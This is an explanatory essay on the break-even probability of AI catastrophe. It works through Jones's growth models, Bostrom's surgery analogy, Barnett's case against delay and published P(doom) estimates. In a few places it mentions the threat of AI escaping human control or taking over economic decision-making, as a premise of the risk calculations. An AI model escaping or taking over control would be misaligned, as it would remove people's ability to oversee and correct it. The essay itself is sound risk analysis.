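# The break-even probability of AI catastrophe: how much risk the benefits of superintelligence could justify

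## What a break-even probability measures

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans at almost all intellectual work. Many people who study it expect large benefits if it goes well, such as cures for most diseases and very fast economic growth, but also see some chance of catastrophe, which here means that AI kills everyone alive. The break-even probability (p*) is the chance of catastrophe at which going ahead with superintelligence has the same expected value as doing something else. Below p*, going ahead has the higher expected value.

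In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction a society should accept for faster growth and longer lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when people alive today should want superintelligence to be launched. Published figures for the break-even probability, p*, range from near zero to above 97 percent, mostly because authors count different things as gains and losses. Little of the spread comes from disagreement about how dangerous AI is, because p* in its simplest form doesn't include an estimate of that danger.

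### From expected value to a formula

To find the expected value of a choice, multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. Let S be the value of success, D the value of catastrophe and N the value of the alternative. If the chance of catastrophe is p, going ahead is worth (1 − p)S + pD. Setting this equal to N and solving for p gives

p* = (S − N) / (S − D)

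The top of the fraction is what success adds to the alternative, and the bottom is the whole distance between success and catastrophe. If death counts as zero, D drops out:

p* = 1 − N/S

Jones arrives at this second expression, writing δ* for p*. He points out that the value of death can be freely set to zero. This is correct, because adding the same amount to S, N and D does not change p*. But if death has a value of zero, life must have a positive value for anyone to prefer it. The size of that value for ordinary life matters a great deal, because it helps determine the ratio N/S.

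Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose the patient can expect 40 more years without an operation and 80 after a successful one, and a failed operation is immediately fatal. Measured in years of life, p* is 1 − 40/80, or 50 percent. If the surgeon estimates the actual risk at 30 percent, operating gives 0.7 × 80 = 56 expected years, compared with 40 without surgery, so the patient should agree to it.

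Now suppose that a safer operation will become available later. Waiting for it is worth 60 expected years, after accounting for the chance that the patient dies first and the risk of the later operation. The p* for operating today falls to 1 − 60/80, or 25 percent. The risk and reward of today's operation have not changed, but if that risk is 30 percent, the patient should now refuse, because operating today gives 56 expected years and waiting gives 60.

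A break-even probability depends on what launching superintelligence is compared with. A now-or-never comparison is between launching at once and never launching, while a now-or-later comparison is between launching at once and launching after a delay in which the risk falls. Bostrom's 97 percent and the cutoffs that Jones calculates both come from now-or-never comparisons, although Jones remarks at the end of his paper that it may be best to hold AI back until the risk is lower.

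The value assigned to catastrophe also need not be zero. If a failed operation left the patient with 20 years of life, p* in the first comparison would rise from 50 to 67 percent. If failure were as bad as 40 years of life are good, p* would fall to 33 percent. This matters for AI because many writers count a permanent loss of human control as doom, even though people might survive it. Bostrom accounts for partial disasters by treating the probability, where needed, as the expected share of humanity that dies.

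Health economists do the same calculation in reverse, asking people for p* and inferring N/S from it. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* sets out the method, called the "standard gamble", step by step. A respondent chooses between living in some state of ill health for certain and a gamble that brings either perfect health or immediate death. The respondent names the lowest chance of perfect health that would make the two options equally attractive, and that chance becomes the value of the state. Someone who answers 90 percent values the state at 0.9, with perfect health at 1, and would accept up to a 10 percent chance of death, which is their p*. Jones and Bostrom instead calculate p* from assumed values of N and S, and the people concerned might not give the same answer if asked.

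### Risk estimates and safety standards

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave his own p* in *Should GPT exist?* (2023), while he was working on safety at OpenAI. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that the person would accept for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He wrote that his own might be as high as 0.02. One commenter replied that nobody could reasonably put the chance of doom below 0.3, so Aaronson's support for the technology was inconsistent. Whether or not the 0.3 is reasonable, comparing a break-even figure with an estimate of the actual risk is the right way to use it.

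Other readers mistook the 0.02 for a forecast, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Aaronson thought the probability of catastrophe was only 2 percent. Aaronson corrected this in a follow-up post, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, and then gave an actual estimate of the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, which coincidentally was also around 2 percent. A breakthrough in AI safety should lower that estimate but not his Faust parameter, while a loss of interest in physics would lower only the parameter. He favored proceeding with extreme caution, partly because he gave AI a similar or higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity from its other dangers, which means he did not treat N in the formula as safe.

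Estimates of the risk are often called P(doom). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes P(doom) as a subjective probability that has no standard method of estimation and can refer to extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilization. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several examples. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio spoke in 2023 of a 20 percent probability of catastrophe, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. Amodei's whole range would favor going ahead if p* were 50 percent, but if p* were 20 percent, the answer would depend on where in that range the risk lay.

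Comparing an estimate of P(doom) with p* is imprecise unless both concern the same event under the same condition. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) calculates P(doom) by multiplying three probabilities: that transformative AI arrives, that it then takes over, and that an AI which has taken over is not both well aligned with human aims and open to correction. Because arrival is uncertain, the result is lower than the risk if transformative AI does arrive. If the chance of arrival is 50 percent and P(doom) is 10 percent, the risk given arrival is 20 percent. The 20 percent figure is much closer to the relevant number for someone deciding whether to build transformative AI.

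Doctors have for decades distinguished the estimated probability of a disease from the thresholds for acting on it. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) had the physician use evidence about the patient to estimate the probability of disease, then compare it with two thresholds that depend largely on the benefits and risks of treatment. If the estimate falls between the two thresholds, the physician should run a test first.

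A safety standard is different from a break-even probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on how much estimated risk is acceptable, which a regulator or company sets in advance. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, PC Gamer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as suggesting that humanity would accept an extinction risk of around 1 in 100 million per year. Over 40 years that adds up to about 1 in 2.5 million, compared with Bengio's estimate of 1 in 5.

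Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators set such numbers through a systematic cost-benefit analysis. Most seem to have copied the thresholds of other industries or countries, while some looked at the risks people already accept in activities such as driving. AI companies mostly don't state a probability. They rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards once a model can do certain things, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The paper separates criteria for accepting a risk from criteria for choosing among options such as deployment, delay and restriction. A break-even probability helps with choosing among options, but it does not by itself make a risk acceptable.

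This is why p* has to be compared with a standard for acceptable risk as well as an estimate of the actual risk. At p* the chooser gains nothing by going ahead, and a rule that allowed every risk up to p* would allow many needless ones. If the patient's surgeon quotes a risk of 30 percent, and sterilizing the instruments would cut it to 10 percent, both numbers are below the break-even of 50 percent for operating rather than doing nothing. But if the hospital let the surgeon skip the sterilizing because 30 percent is below break-even, the patient would lose 16 expected years of life. Some standards are meant to prevent this by requiring operators to make a risk as low as reasonably practicable. Others depend on whether the people exposed have consented, which the formula for p* doesn't include.

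### How the outcomes get their values

So far S, N and D have been years of life. More generally they are utilities, numbers for how much a person or a society wants an outcome. Expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome. Much of the argument over p* is about how to assign utilities to long lives, wealth and death.

If the mortality hazard, the yearly chance of dying, stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by that hazard. The patient's 40 years then correspond to a hazard of 2.5 percent a year and the 80 years to 1.25 percent, so p* is 1 − 1.25/2.5, which is again 50 percent. Real hazards rise with age, but assuming a constant one keeps the algebra short.

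Discounting reduces the value of later benefits at a fixed yearly rate. The hazard already includes the chance of dying before a benefit arrives, so the discount rate here covers only what Bostrom calls pure time preference, or caring less about what happens further in the future. With a constant hazard, discounting works like extra mortality, so a life is worth one divided by the sum of the hazard and the discount rate. At 3 percent a year, the patient's 40 years shrink to 18.2 and the 80 years to 23.5. This lowers p* from 50 percent to 23 percent, because most of what the operation offers lies far in the future, where discounting reduces it most.

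Curvature (γ) measures how fast extra years, or extra consumption, lose value as a person has more of them. Bostrom observes that few people would take a coin flip that either doubles their remaining lifespan or kills them at once, which is the patient's operation at a 50 percent risk. A common way to model this reluctance is to make the value of x years proportional to x^(1 − γ). With γ at zero, every year counts the same and the coin flip is an even bet. With γ at 0.26, a value Bostrom takes from health economics, a patient choosing between a certain 40 years and a gamble on 80 has a p* of 40 percent, and with γ at 0.5 it is 29 percent. Jones applies curvature to consumption, where economists usually assume a γ of 1 or more, and above 1 even infinite wealth has finite value.

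People differ in how much risk they tolerate, so two people can agree on every fact about AI and still have different break-even probabilities. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones suggests that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. He also cautions that his results are neither predictions nor prescriptions.

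A break-even probability also depends on whose utility is counted. On a person-affecting view, only the interests of people who already exist count in this choice, while on an impersonal view the lives of people who might exist in future count too. Jones illustrates the difference by comparing a disaster certain to kill a tenth of the population with a one-in-ten chance of extinction. Both give each living person a 10 percent chance of dying, but many people feel that the risk of extinction is worse. One obvious reason is future lives, since the survivors of the first disaster can have descendants.

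Counting future people can change p* greatly. If everyone alive faces the patient's choice together, and only a catastrophe would prevent future people from living, we might add 3,920 years of future lives per living person to both S and N. S becomes 4,000, N becomes 3,960, and p* falls from 50 percent to 1 percent. This assumes that success does nothing for those future people. If it lengthened their lives in the same proportion as the patient's, N/S would again be one half and p* would return to 50 percent.

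The published figures differ because of four choices: what success brings, what the alternative is, who counts, and how the decision-maker values risk. Bostrom gets 97 percent by assuming that success brings very long lives and that the alternative is never launching superintelligence, counting only people now alive, and giving every year of life equal weight. Jones also compares using AI with never using it, but his cutoffs are only a few percent when success brings economic growth alone and the risk-aversion parameter γ is 2 or 3.

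## How much risk the growth models accept

Jones's paper contains two models. In the first, society can switch AI on and off, and every year of use brings more growth and more risk. In the second, society decides once whether to launch AI and faces the whole risk immediately. Both have a "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who adds up everyone's utility and picks the option with the highest expected total. Economists use the planner to work out what would be best for a society that could act as one person.

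### Running AI until life is too valuable to risk

In the first model, AI raises consumption per person at a yearly rate g while it is running, and brings a yearly extinction risk of δ. After T years, consumption is e^(gT) times its starting level and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the algebra short, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the same amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximize

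e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where c₀ is consumption today, u(c) is the utility of a year of life with consumption c, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate multiply every option by the same amount here, so neither affects the choice.

Running AI for one more year means a probability δ of losing u(c) in every future year. It also raises consumption by a proportion g, which is worth g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. The planner keeps going while the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stops when

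v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra consumption benefits them less. A fast-growing society therefore reaches a point where another year of AI isn't worth the danger, and a rich society reaches it sooner than a poor one.

Jones puts v at about 6 in the United States today. The estimate comes from the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from what people pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. If people will pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. That is roughly the usual American figure for a 40-year-old, who might live 40 more years, so each year is worth about $250,000. Dividing this by average annual consumption, which is around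 $40,000 in Jones's calculation, gives a little over 6. A year of life can be worth several times what a person spends in it because the last few dollars of spending add much less to well-being than the first few, which pay for food and shelter.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), u(c) = 6 + log c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, and v(c) equals u(c). Jones sets g at 10 percent and δ at 1 percent, so g/δ is 10. The planner therefore runs AI until 6 + log c reaches 10, when consumption is e⁴, or about 55, times today's level. For comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. At 10 percent a year, the 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the total risk is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 percent.

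If δ is 2 percent instead, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never switches AI on. Doubling the yearly risk therefore lowers the chance of extinction the planner accepts from one in three to zero.

Higher curvature also shortens the run. At γ = 2, the utility function that gives v = 6 today is u(c) = 7 − 1/c, so v(c) = 7c − 1. v(c) reaches 10 when consumption is 11/7 (about 1.57) times today's level. With δ back at 1 percent, the planner stops after four and a half years and has accepted a total risk of 4 percent. At γ = 3, the run lasts 2.4 years, consumption rises by 27 percent and the total risk is 2 percent.

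The one-in-three risk in the logarithmic case is the optimal amount, not the break-even probability. A year of life has a utility of 6 today and 10 with 55 times the consumption. If the planner had to choose between the whole 40-year package and no growth at all, p* would be 1 − 6/10, or 40 percent. Running AI for about 95 years, at a total risk of 61 percent, would be only as good as never starting. Stopping at 40 years is better because in every later year the expected loss of life outweighs the added consumption.

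These results are sensitive to v, and a different estimate of American consumption is enough to reverse the working paper's "never" result. The later *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) kept the $10 million but used consumption of $56,000 per person, which makes the remaining life of an average American worth about 180 years of consumption. Spread over 40 years, that implies a v of about 4.5. With log utility and a yearly risk of 2 percent, the planner would then run AI for five years, at a total risk of about 10 percent, instead of never using it. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the run would lengthen from 40 years to 55 and the total risk would rise to 42 percent.

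The first model also assumes that the economy stops growing when AI is switched off. When Houlden (2024) allowed 2 percent growth without AI in *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for effective altruists, the optimal time to run AI under near-logarithmic utility fell from 37 years to 15. A bigger difficulty for superintelligence is the assumption that people can switch it off. The later paper by Jones quotes Stuart Russell asking how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. If they can't, a planner who intends to stop after four and a half years may not be able to, and a model with one irreversible decision is more suitable.

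### A single risk at launch

In Jones's second model, a launch permanently changes the growth rate and may lower mortality, but it also carries a one-time probability of killing everyone at once. The planner compares launching with never launching, so the cutoff is p* = 1 − N/S. One advantage over the first model is that calculating p* doesn't require guessing a yearly extinction risk.

The planner calculates N and S by adding up the discounted utility of everyone alive at each date, including people born later. Jones sets the discount rate minus the birth rate at 1 percent a year. A mortality rate of 1 percent a year, which implies a life expectancy of 100 years, raises the effective discount rate to 2 percent. Without AI, consumption grows at 2 percent a year, as it has in the United States for about 150 years.

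At γ = 2, a year of life has utility 7 − 1/c. The constant 7, discounted at 2 percent forever, is worth 7/0.02 = 350. The 1/c term shrinks at 2 percent a year as consumption grows, so its discounted total is 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 25, and N is 350 − 25 = 325. If AI raises growth to 10 percent, that total falls to 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 8.3, and S is 350 − 8.3 = 341.7. The break-even probability is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 percent.

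Jones gives these values of p*, where "infinite consumption" means an economic singularity on the day of launch:

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

In the column for 10 percent growth, p* falls by a factor of seven between the first row and the second, and many people's γ might lie between those rows. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. Jones doesn't report that case, but his formula gives a p* of 10 percent for 10 percent growth and 17 percent for infinite consumption. Dario Amodei's range for the chance of a civilizational catastrophe starts at 10 percent. Growth alone would justify a launch everywhere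 in that range if γ is 1.01, but nowhere in it if γ is 2.

### Why infinite wealth adds so little

In Jones's results, p* at γ = 2 is 4.9 percent with 10 percent growth and rises only to 7.1 percent if everyone becomes infinitely rich overnight (second column of the table).

This is because utility has an upper bound when γ is above 1. With u(c) = 7 − 1/c, a year at today's average American consumption has a utility of 6. Doubling consumption raises that to 6.5, a tenfold increase raises it to 6.9, and infinite consumption would raise it to 7. An average American therefore already has six-sevenths of the maximum utility that consumption could provide in a year. In the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Jones (2025) gives the example that people need a fourth flat-screen television less than they need more years to enjoy the ones they have.

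The 7.1 percent is the product of two fractions. If consumption without AI stayed at today's level forever, infinite consumption would raise each year's utility from 6 to 7, and p* would be 1 − 6/7 = 1/7, or 14.3 percent. But ordinary growth of 2 percent a year gradually narrows that gap of 1 in utility without AI. Discounted at 2 percent a year, a constant gap of 1 adds up to 1/0.02 = 50, while a gap that starts at 1 and shrinks by 2 percent a year adds up to 1/0.04 = 25. Ordinary growth therefore provides half of the benefit of infinite consumption, and p* is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1 percent. At γ = 3, the same steps give 1/13 × 1/3, or 2.6 percent.

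With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, because infinite consumption has infinite utility and the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction to get it. Jones calls this unappealing and notes that a large economic literature also favors values of γ above 1. That is a fair reason to distrust logarithmic utility at extreme wealth, but it doesn't establish where the ceiling is.

The ceiling of 7 is calculated from v = 6 and the choice of γ = 2, which describe how people value money at present levels of consumption. Houlden reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that someone with infinite wealth today could probably live better than someone with infinite wealth a thousand years ago, because there are more things to buy, such as modern medicines. If new products raise the ceiling, AI that invents many of them could do more good than Jones's formula allows. If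 AI brought infinite consumption and also raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, S would be 8/0.02 = 400, and p* would be 1 − 325/400, or 19 percent instead of 7. Existing data on wages and spending can't show whether AI would raise the ceiling this much.

A more recent model depends on the same assumption. *The Economics of p(doom)*, in its April 2026 revision, models how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate for faster growth after AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. In its best scenario, output grows at close to the pace of computing hardware, which has historically been 20 to 30 percent a year. If risk aversion is at a level Growiec and Prettner consider realistic, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might prefer not to develop the technology at all if some risk had to remain. These results reverse only if utility is unbounded.

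Faster growth makes little difference to p* if utility is bounded. Assuming growth of 30 percent a year in Jones's second model raises p* from 4.9 to 6.3 percent at γ = 2, but from 36 to 67 percent with logarithmic utility (γ = 1). Whether AI will bring fast or extremely fast growth may therefore have little effect on how much risk people should accept if they agree that γ is 2, but a large effect if they think it is 1.

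### Longer lives

AI that could multiply economic growth by five might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones models this by cutting mortality from 1 to 0.5 percent a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With 10 percent growth, this raises p* from 4.9 to 29.0 percent at γ = 2, and from 1.9 to 26.5 percent at γ = 3.

Almost all of that increase comes from the extra years of life. At γ = 2, halving mortality while leaving growth at 2 percent would give a p* of 26 percent. Also raising growth to 10 percent adds only about three points.

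Longer life isn't subject to the same diminishing returns as consumption. Extra consumption adds to utility through u(c), which flattens as c increases, while an extra year of life adds another whole u(c). Apart from discounting, the model gives the 150th year as much weight as the 50th. Jones describes mortality and extinction as being in the same units, since death from cancer and death from AI are the same to the individual, for whom the total risk of dying is what counts. A summary of his May 2023 lecture by Markus' Academy, an online series at Princeton, calls this a choice of "lives vs lives" rather than "lives vs consumption".

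The figures settle near 25 percent because consumption gains stop mattering as γ rises, leaving only the effective discount rate. Halving mortality lowers that rate from 2 percent to 1.5 percent, so p* approaches 1 − 1.5/2. Without the planner's 1 percent of discounting on top of mortality, p* would approach 50 percent, as for the surgical patient.

Jones assumes a doubling of life expectancy, which is a very large benefit, without deriving it from anything AI is known to be able to do. But even if AI cut mortality by only a tenth, from 1 to 0.9 percent a year, p* at γ = 2 with 10 percent growth would be 9.7 percent, about twice the 4.9 percent for growth alone. The lower figure is therefore probably too low for anyone who expects a successful launch to bring even moderate medical progress.

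The 29.0 percent may be too high even within Jones's framework, for two reasons. First, Jones assumes that without AI the economy would grow but mortality would stay at 1 percent forever. If ordinary medicine would soon lower mortality to 0.8 percent, N would rise and p* would be about 21 percent. Second, each additional year of life may be worth less than the one before, which is not part of Jones's model. Applying Bostrom's γ of 0.26 to the discounted years would lower the 25 percent to roughly 19. Neither change lowers p* to its level for growth alone.

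Jones also tries a lower discount rate, which gives more weight to the distant future. The lower rate reduces the cutoffs if AI leaves mortality unchanged and raises them sharply if AI reduces mortality.

### Changes since the working paper

The figures so far come from the November 2023 working paper. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024), the version published in American Economic Review: Insights, addresses the same question, but Jones's later statements of the results differ from the working paper on the cutoff for growth alone when γ is 2. The working paper gives 4.9 percent. His October 2025 slides, which cite the published article, give "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, so the cutoff seems to have fallen by more than half. With log utility, the slides give a cutoff of 33 percent. In May 2024, SIEPR quoted Jones as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4 percent to 25 percent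 or more.

A change in the model may be the reason. The version that Houlden summarized in April 2024 discounts twice, once because individuals prefer benefits sooner and again when society compares generations. Depending on the discount rates, this can give more weight to people born later. They would be fairly rich even with 2 percent growth, so they gain less from the extra consumption AI would bring but lose just as much from extinction.

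The longevity result has hardly changed. In the version Houlden describes, the cutoff is about 25 percent for AI that raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years and brings infinite consumption, and Jones gives the same figure for γ = 3 in the slides. For growth alone at γ = 2, "a few percent" is a safer estimate than 4.9 percent.

### Do growth and danger come together?

Jones acknowledges that some of his inputs rest on little evidence. He calls the extinction risks of 1 and 2 percent a year "completely made up", and says he chose 10 percent growth to give AI the benefit of the doubt. In a standard model where growth depends on the number of researchers, that rate would require their number to grow at least five times as fast as it does now. AI could in principle achieve this, because one trained system can run as millions of copies.

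AI might also fail to raise growth. In the 2025 slides, Jones points out that electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet automated much work while American growth stayed near 2 percent. A common explanation is that essential tasks that are hard to improve hold back the rest of the economy, however fast everything else gets. Jones raises the pessimistic possibility that AI is just the latest in a line of inventions that have kept growth from slowing. AI would still have some value in that case. If growth would otherwise drop to 1 percent and AI kept it at 2 percent, p* at γ = 2 would be 2.6 percent. Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

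The model also assumes that the benefits and the danger come together. Jones argues that they are likely to be correlated, because an AI able to transform the economy is also the kind most able to escape human control. If so, uncertainty about how powerful AI will become has little effect on p*. If AI turns out to be weak, there is little growth and little danger, so the decision hardly matters. The planner can focus on the case where AI is powerful, where the 4.9 percent still applies.

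The correlation could fail, though, if AI brought the danger without the growth or some of the growth without the danger, and either would lower the cutoff. Suppose the danger is present in any case, but the 10 percent growth has only an even chance of materializing, perhaps because of the bottlenecks in Jones's slides. At γ = 2, p* falls to 2.5 percent. Or suppose that less capable AI, with no extinction risk, could raise growth to 5 percent by itself. The alternative to superintelligence is then a society that is already getting rich quickly, and p* for going further is only 1.7 percent. I think the second case matters more for policy, because it makes the cutoff depend on how much of the benefit requires the most dangerous systems.

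### Larger populations

In Jones's model, halving mortality leaves births unchanged, so people live longer and the population grows faster. harsimony thought it odd that AI could double lifespans and create infinite wealth without changing the birth rate, especially if digital minds count as people. harsimony's modified model replaces births minus deaths with a single population growth rate that AI can change. If AI raises that rate from 1 to 2 percent a year, the planner accepts a 52 percent risk, compared with 30 percent in the original model.

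Houlden describes a similar effect in the first model. If the population grows at rate n while AI is running, the planner's stopping rule becomes v(c) = g/(δ − n), so new people offset the expected deaths. A yearly extinction risk of 2 percent with population growth of 1 percent has the same effect as a risk of 1 percent with no growth. If n is at least as large as δ, the planner never has a reason to stop. This follows from adding up utility over everyone who will ever live, and many people would reject the claim that a larger population makes up for a greater chance of extinction.

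harsimony was uneasy about it too. In the modified model, the accepted risk rises in a straight line with population growth after AI. It reaches 100 percent when that growth rate equals the discount rate, because the value of the future is then infinite, and beyond this point the formula gives impossible risks of more than 100 percent. Repeated decisions make the problem worse. A society that accepted a 30 percent risk on five separate occasions would have about a 17 percent chance of surviving them all.

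To make the planner more cautious, harsimony tried giving additional people diminishing value, as Jones does for additional consumption. The accepted risk is 36 percent using the logarithm of population instead of population, and 8 percent using a more sharply curved function. The logarithmic result is hard to interpret because harsimony sets the starting population to 1 for convenience. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the people alive at the start count for nothing and all the value comes from later growth. Starting from 8 billion people, the logarithm is already about 23, and an extra percentage point of population growth changes it slowly. harsimony ran into the same issue with the more curved function, where using today's population made the required chance of survival 92 percent regardless of how AI affected population growth.

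harsimony also counted a median of 25 percent in a list of published P(doom) estimates, and suggested that the planner in most of these versions would go ahead with AI. That is true of the versions with cutoffs of 30, 36 and 52 percent, provided that the estimates on the list refer to extinction from a launch. The version with a cutoff of 8 percent gives the opposite answer.

Jones's longevity result does not depend on creating extra people. The same equations describe one living person who discounts the future at 1 percent a year, has a 1 percent chance of dying each year and does not care about future generations. That person's p* is also 29.0 percent at γ = 2 if AI brings 10 percent growth and halves mortality. But a constant 1 percent chance of dying implies a life expectancy of another 100 years, which almost nobody alive today has. For someone who can expect 40 more years, the equivalent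 chance is 2.5 percent a year, and if AI halved it, p* would be 40 percent.

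## The calculation for people now alive

The highest published break-even figures come from a calculation that counts only people now alive, whereas Jones's planner also counts people not yet born. Everyone alive today will die, most within several decades, unless medicine improves far beyond its present state. Superintelligence might bring that improvement, so existing people could gain from its launch even if the risk of catastrophe were large.

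### Barnett's case against waiting

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett made this argument in posts and comments during 2025. He was answering effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, who wanted to delay AI for the sake of future generations. Barnett reasoned that an AI powerful enough to wipe out humanity would almost certainly be powerful enough to transform medicine, so a long delay would deprive many living people of their chance of a much longer life. He thought delay made sense for someone who was unusually averse to risk or who put the chance of extinction above about 50 percent, and that acceleration was the better personal choice for someone who put it below about 15 percent. He offered these as rough thresholds and did not calculate a p*.

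He gave a numerical example in which AI carries a 2 percent risk of extinction and a ten-year pause would halve it. Around 68 million people would die in each year of the pause, or 680 million in total, which is 8.3 percent of the world's population. If AI could have saved all of them, the pause would expose the average living person to an 8.3 percent chance of death in order to remove a 1 percent chance. By this count, a pause benefits existing people only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points for each year it lasts.

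Most of the 680 million would be old, but Barnett argued that their deaths should count as much as children's, because if AI greatly extends lifespans, an 80-year-old who dies just before it arrives loses about as many years as a child does. The example is more sensitive to the assumption that AI would prevent every death. If it prevented half of them, the bar would fall to about 0.4 points a year. The bar is also an average, and it differs greatly by age. One person who replied to Barnett was in their mid-twenties, with little chance of dying from natural causes in the next 20 years, and thought slowing AI down was a very good deal.

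Barnett's values are not purely person-affecting. In *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, he wrote in April 2024 that he valued currently existing people to a substantial but not overwhelming degree, and that he probably wouldn't cure aging if doing so raised the probability of human extinction by 40 percentage points. That puts his p* for a cure for aging below 40 percent. He has said that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) again based the case on benefits to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress, greater prosperity and a wider variety of products.

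### Bostrom's heart patient

Bostrom turned the same argument into a formal model, partly in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) calls for a global ban on advanced AI. He replies that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day.

The patient in Bostrom's surgery analogy has advanced heart disease and a few months to live. The chance of a fatal heart attack on any one day is small, but it adds up. A bypass operation concentrates the danger in a single day, and if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which other writers had used for AI. A person can stay safe by refusing to play Russian roulette, but a heart patient who refuses surgery soon dies of the disease.

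The analogy is a good reason to count the dangers of both launching and not launching, but most people are much healthier than this patient. If the patient has six months to live without the operation and ten years after a successful one, p* is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95 percent. A person with 40 years left would need about 800 years of life after a successful launch to have the same p*. Humanity's high figure depends on a huge extension of life, while the heart patient's is high mainly because death is near. The patient can also decide for themselves, but not everyone affected by a launch can.

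Bostrom limits the calculation to what he calls "mundane" considerations, which exclude topics such as alien civilizations and the moral status of digital minds. He also adopts the person-affecting view only for the sake of the analysis. When readers objected, he replied that he would not argue for it as the correct view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. Other objections to leaving out future people concern the view, not the arithmetic.

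Even on this view, people's interests needn't be selfish. An old person might want a later and safer launch for the sake of a grandchild, and the grandchild might want an earlier one for the sake of the grandparent. Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out, but that seems doubtful for a one-off, high-risk choice. A grandparent with five years left may personally gain a great deal from the gamble and still refuse it because it could kill a grandchild with 80 years left.

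### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom's simplest model is a now-or-never comparison. The average living person can expect another 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 years after a successful launch. If the launch has a probability p of killing everyone at once, it gives (1 − p) × 1,400 expected years. This is more than 40 as long as p is below

p* = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1 percent

At a 90 percent risk, launching would still give each person 140 expected years, three and a half times as many as never launching.

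The figure of 40 years is the rounded difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age of the world's population, a little over 30. This probably understates the years people have left, because someone who has survived to 30 can expect to live past 73. But using 45 years instead of 40 hardly changes the result, giving a p* of 96.8 percent.

Bostrom gets 1,400 years by assuming that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's mortality at the level of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. Between 0.05 and 0.08 percent of that group die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. At 0.07 percent a year, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or about 1,430 years, which Bostrom rounds down. Rates of 0.05 and 0.08 percent would give life expectancies of 2,000 and 1,250 years, and a p* of 98.0 and 96.8 percent, respectively.

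If the risk of death stays constant, lifespans would vary widely around the life expectancy of 1,400 years. Around 7 percent of people would die in the first century and half within 970 years, while a minority would live for several thousand. They would no longer age but could still drown or die in a car crash. Bostrom considers the estimate conservative, since superintelligence might also reduce accidents, infections and suicides. The model assumes that superintelligence could stop aging, which is a factual question.

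If superintelligence left aging alone and added only 20 years, p* would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3 percent. Bostrom gives cutoffs for both lifespans, and for cases where each year after the launch is also better than a year now:

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

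Quality makes little difference in the first row, where length alone already brings p* close to its maximum. In the second row, quality matters more than the 20 extra years, because doubling quality counts the same as doubling length. Sixty years at twice the quality are worth 120 ordinary years.

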